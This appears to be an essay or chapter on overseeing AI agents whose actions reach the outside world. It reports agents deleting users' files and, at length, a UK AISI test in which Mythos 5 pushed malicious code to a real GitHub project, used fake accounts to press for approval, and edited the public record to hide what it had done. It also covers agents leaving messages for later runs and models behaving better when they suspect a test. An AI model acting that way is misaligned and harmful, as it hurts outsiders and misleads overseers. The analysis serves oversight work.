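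Negotiation leaves some state to check, but it may not be enough to show how well the agent did. Suppose an agent is buying a van for a company that will pay up to $20,000. The agent mentions this limit in its second email, and the seller, who would have accepted $17,000, holds out for $19,500. Both mailboxes contain every message, and the contract shows the price. But neither mailbox contains the seller's minimum, so the company can't tell that disclosing the limit cost it $2,500. The company could withdraw from the deal, but the seller would still know its limit.

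### Two reports of lost files

Many computers keep no history of office files, even though the files sit on a disk where a program can copy them. The trash folder keeps files that a person deletes with the mouse, but an agent's delete command usually bypasses it. Windows and macOS both include backup software that saves old versions, but the user has to set it up.

In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project folder in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a single Reddit post, since deleted, so neither the number nor the cause is established. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, and the developer could hardly have stopped it in time. Git might not have saved the project, because deleting the whole project also deletes its `.git` folder,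 leaving only the commits that the developer had pushed to another machine.

The second report comes from William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who gave Claude a task that involved renumbering pages. Claude deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. He recovered the files through Dropbox, a cloud storage service.

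Dropbox copies changes, including deletions, from a user's computer to its own servers. If it kept only the latest version, it would have lost the notes seconds after the computer did. It could restore them because it also keeps deleted files for a limited time. That time could easily have run out before anyone noticed the loss, because a professor who opens this term's syllabus every week might not look for last year's notes until the course is taught again.

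The agent apologized to Baude and blamed its own carelessness. That explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, as are the confessions of the agents that deleted Lemkin's and Crane's databases.

### A test that reached real people

Dropbox could return Baude's files because the damage was to files. In July 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to deal with an agent whose most serious actions were sending messages and posts to strangers.

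UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

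In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public GitHub project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The agent then used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI discovered this on July 28, when its security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic leaving a test machine. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the code submission, and stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned behavior had started on July 25. AISI admits it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, which could have caught the behavior sooner. A check of the simulated network's final state wouldn't have helped, because the harm was outside that network.

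The transcripts then let AISI work out what the agent had done and in what order. This was especially useful because, after people challenged the submission, the agent edited the public record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The project's page could have misled later visitors, but the transcripts still contained the original steps.

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on October 23. A few researchers at both organizations read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR, an outside evaluator, for independent review.

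### Replaying the decision

A transcript shows what an agent did, but not what it would have done with different information. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested this by resuming a run from a saved point after making changes.

Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary (compaction). The researchers had the transcript summarized just before the agent submitted the code. They added facts to the summary that the agent might have come across earlier, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Another program, with no internet access, generated fake results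 for the model's tool calls.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it still attacked in every trial, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The model's answers about the attack were therefore a poor predictor of what it would do. Of the six other models, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people.

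This is much stronger evidence than the agent's own explanation of the incident would have been. During the original run, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If that mistake had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack, but the correction mostly didn't.

These results still call for some caution because a model may treat a line in a summary as less binding than an instruction from the user, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. They also rely heavily on the reasoning the model wrote before acting, which they have no clear way to verify. And AISI could restart the agent from a saved point but couldn't restart the maintainer, so the replays show how the model treats a program imitating a stranger.

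### What no reset could reach

Each agent worked in a virtual machine that AISI could shut down and discard. Discarding the machine did not remove the accounts and posts on GitHub or the messages the agent had sent. AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users it had interacted with.

Discarding virtual machines didn't keep the test runs separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Part of the environment was on someone else's servers, so resetting the sandbox didn't give each run the fresh start that testers normally assume. The affected runs therefore weren't independent trials, which makes a count such as nine runs in 43 harder to interpret.

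People also couldn't get back the time they spent dealing with the agent. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. The maintainer had to resist pressure from people who didn't exist, and may well trust the next unknown contributor less.

AISI's transcripts are also limited as evidence of harm, because they contain what the agent sent and any replies it received, but not what happened on the recipients' computers. If someone had run a harmful file and never mentioned it, the transcripts might contain no sign of it. AISI is appropriately modest in saying that its investigation "has not identified" any real-world harm.

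### Searching the transcripts

AISI knew which 122 runs to read, but investigators who don't know where to look can miss incidents even when they have a complete set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns separate tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access but actually had it because of a setup error. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search relied on an agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

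Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet use, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. AISI has also reviewed transcripts from its old tests, around 40,000 of them according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

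A log of outgoing connections would have made the first pass far simpler, because it would have shown which runs reached the internet regardless of what the agents had been told or had written about it.

### Version history for office work

The gap for office files is the easiest one in the table to close. A company can keep agents' work in a folder and save its old versions to a service that the agents have no password for. YoloFS would also have protected Baude's notes if he had reviewed the agent's changes before committing them.

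Keeping the versions helps only if someone notices the mistake. Comparing versions is harder for documents than for code. Renumbering a 300-page document changes every page, so a list of differences would have at least 300 entries, and a missing paragraph on page 212 would be easy to overlook. A better check would remove the page numbers from both versions and compare the remaining text, which should match exactly if the agent did only what the user asked.

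That works because renumbering has a clear rule about what must stay the same. But if a user asks an agent to make a report more persuasive, nearly every sentence may legitimately change. The user could still restore an earlier version from the version history, but a program couldn't pick out the harmful edits.

### Drafts held for review

Messages can't be called back, so the natural safeguard is to hold them as drafts, as Atomix and Cordon do. A draft is state that a person can read, change or delete before it affects anyone. If AISI had held all posts, emails and code submissions for approval, Mythos 5's submission would presumably have stopped at that step.

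The time needed for review depends on the volume of work. If a customer service agent writes 500 emails a day, reviewing them at one minute each would take more than eight hours, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the reviewer finished. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

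Holding only unusual messages is more practical. The company could let routine replies to existing customers go out, and hold any message that goes to a new address, has an attachment or promises money. For the van, it could approve a range of terms in advance and hold any offer outside that range. But that rule wouldn't catch the email that revealed the company's limit, so the company would also need a rule about confidential figures.

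AISI's incident also shows where this approach can fail. An agent with open internet access can create an account on a website and write from there, so an outbox that covers only the company's own mail would miss what it writes. The hold has to apply to every route out of the sandbox. AISI is adding finer controls to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test.

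### Rehearsal with simulated people

Before an agent deals with real people, a company can have it practice on simulated ones. The tester then knows facts that would be unknown in live work. In a simulated sale, for example, the tester sets the seller's minimum price at $17,000 and can measure exactly how much the agent overpaid. The tester can also run the simulation a hundred times without bothering real people.

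Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar on a large scale, writing 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident and testing eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%. So the July incident wasn't a fluke, which a single transcript could not have established.

These results are hard to interpret because models can notice the simulation. In 89% of trials, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt, in which case 32% would be too high an estimate for real work. For newer Claude models, the estimates may be too low. They attacked far less than Mythos 5 did, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and they may behave better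 when they think they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI doesn't rule out that awareness of the test explains it.

A good result in rehearsal is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. If an agent reveals its price limit to a simulated seller, the company has found a real weakness, but if the agent keeps the limit secret, the company should still check some of its live negotiations.

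### Receipts from the other side

When someone else holds the record, the overseer could ask for a copy. Banks and card processors already provide one because their customers insist on it. Figuera's Sello would extend this to other services by having them sign a receipt for each request an agent makes.

Receipts work well for payments and bookings, where the receiving service can record what happened. They help less with negotiation. A seller's mail server can confirm that an email arrived, but the seller has no reason to confirm that the email revealed the buyer's limit.

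Receipts would also have been little use in the AISI incident. An agent that opens a fake account wouldn't present its owner's Sello token, so the website couldn't connect the account with AISI. Receipts can confirm the actions an agent takes under its own identity, but to find its other actions, the overseer needs its own record of outgoing traffic, which is how AISI found them.

### When the outcome is not a state

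All of these remedies depend on the agent's work ending in some state of the world that a better record would capture, and some work doesn't. Suppose a tenants' charity uses an agent to answer legal questions, and the agent tells a tenant that she has 30 days to appeal an eviction when she has 21. She loses her home on day 25. The agent has changed no file or account, the charity's log has a perfect copy of the answer, and a final-state check would confirm that the tenant received it.

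The log does help once somebody spots the error. If the charity finds that the agent has given 40 tenants the wrong deadline, it can search the log for their names and call those who still have time. Without the log, it could only publish a general warning. But the log alone doesn't reveal the error, so the charity also needs a lawyer to read a sample of the answers, or a program to compare every deadline the agent gave with a list that a lawyer has checked.

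Parts of most advice can be checked this way. A program can redo a calculation or confirm that a court case exists and contains the quoted words. The messages between model and harness can show whether the agent read the lease before giving an opinion on it. These checks don't cover judgments, such as whether the tenant should accept a $3,000 settlement. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see if it works, whereas in law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

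Even the eventual result is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. If the tenant rejects the settlement and loses in court, the advice may still have been sound, since someone with a 70% chance of winning will lose 30% of the time. The charity could compare results across several hundred similar cases, but that takes years, and the agent will probably be running on a different model by then. Advice to do nothing is even harder to check, because a tenant who hears that she has no case and goes home leaves no court record to compare, and she may never learn that she would have won.
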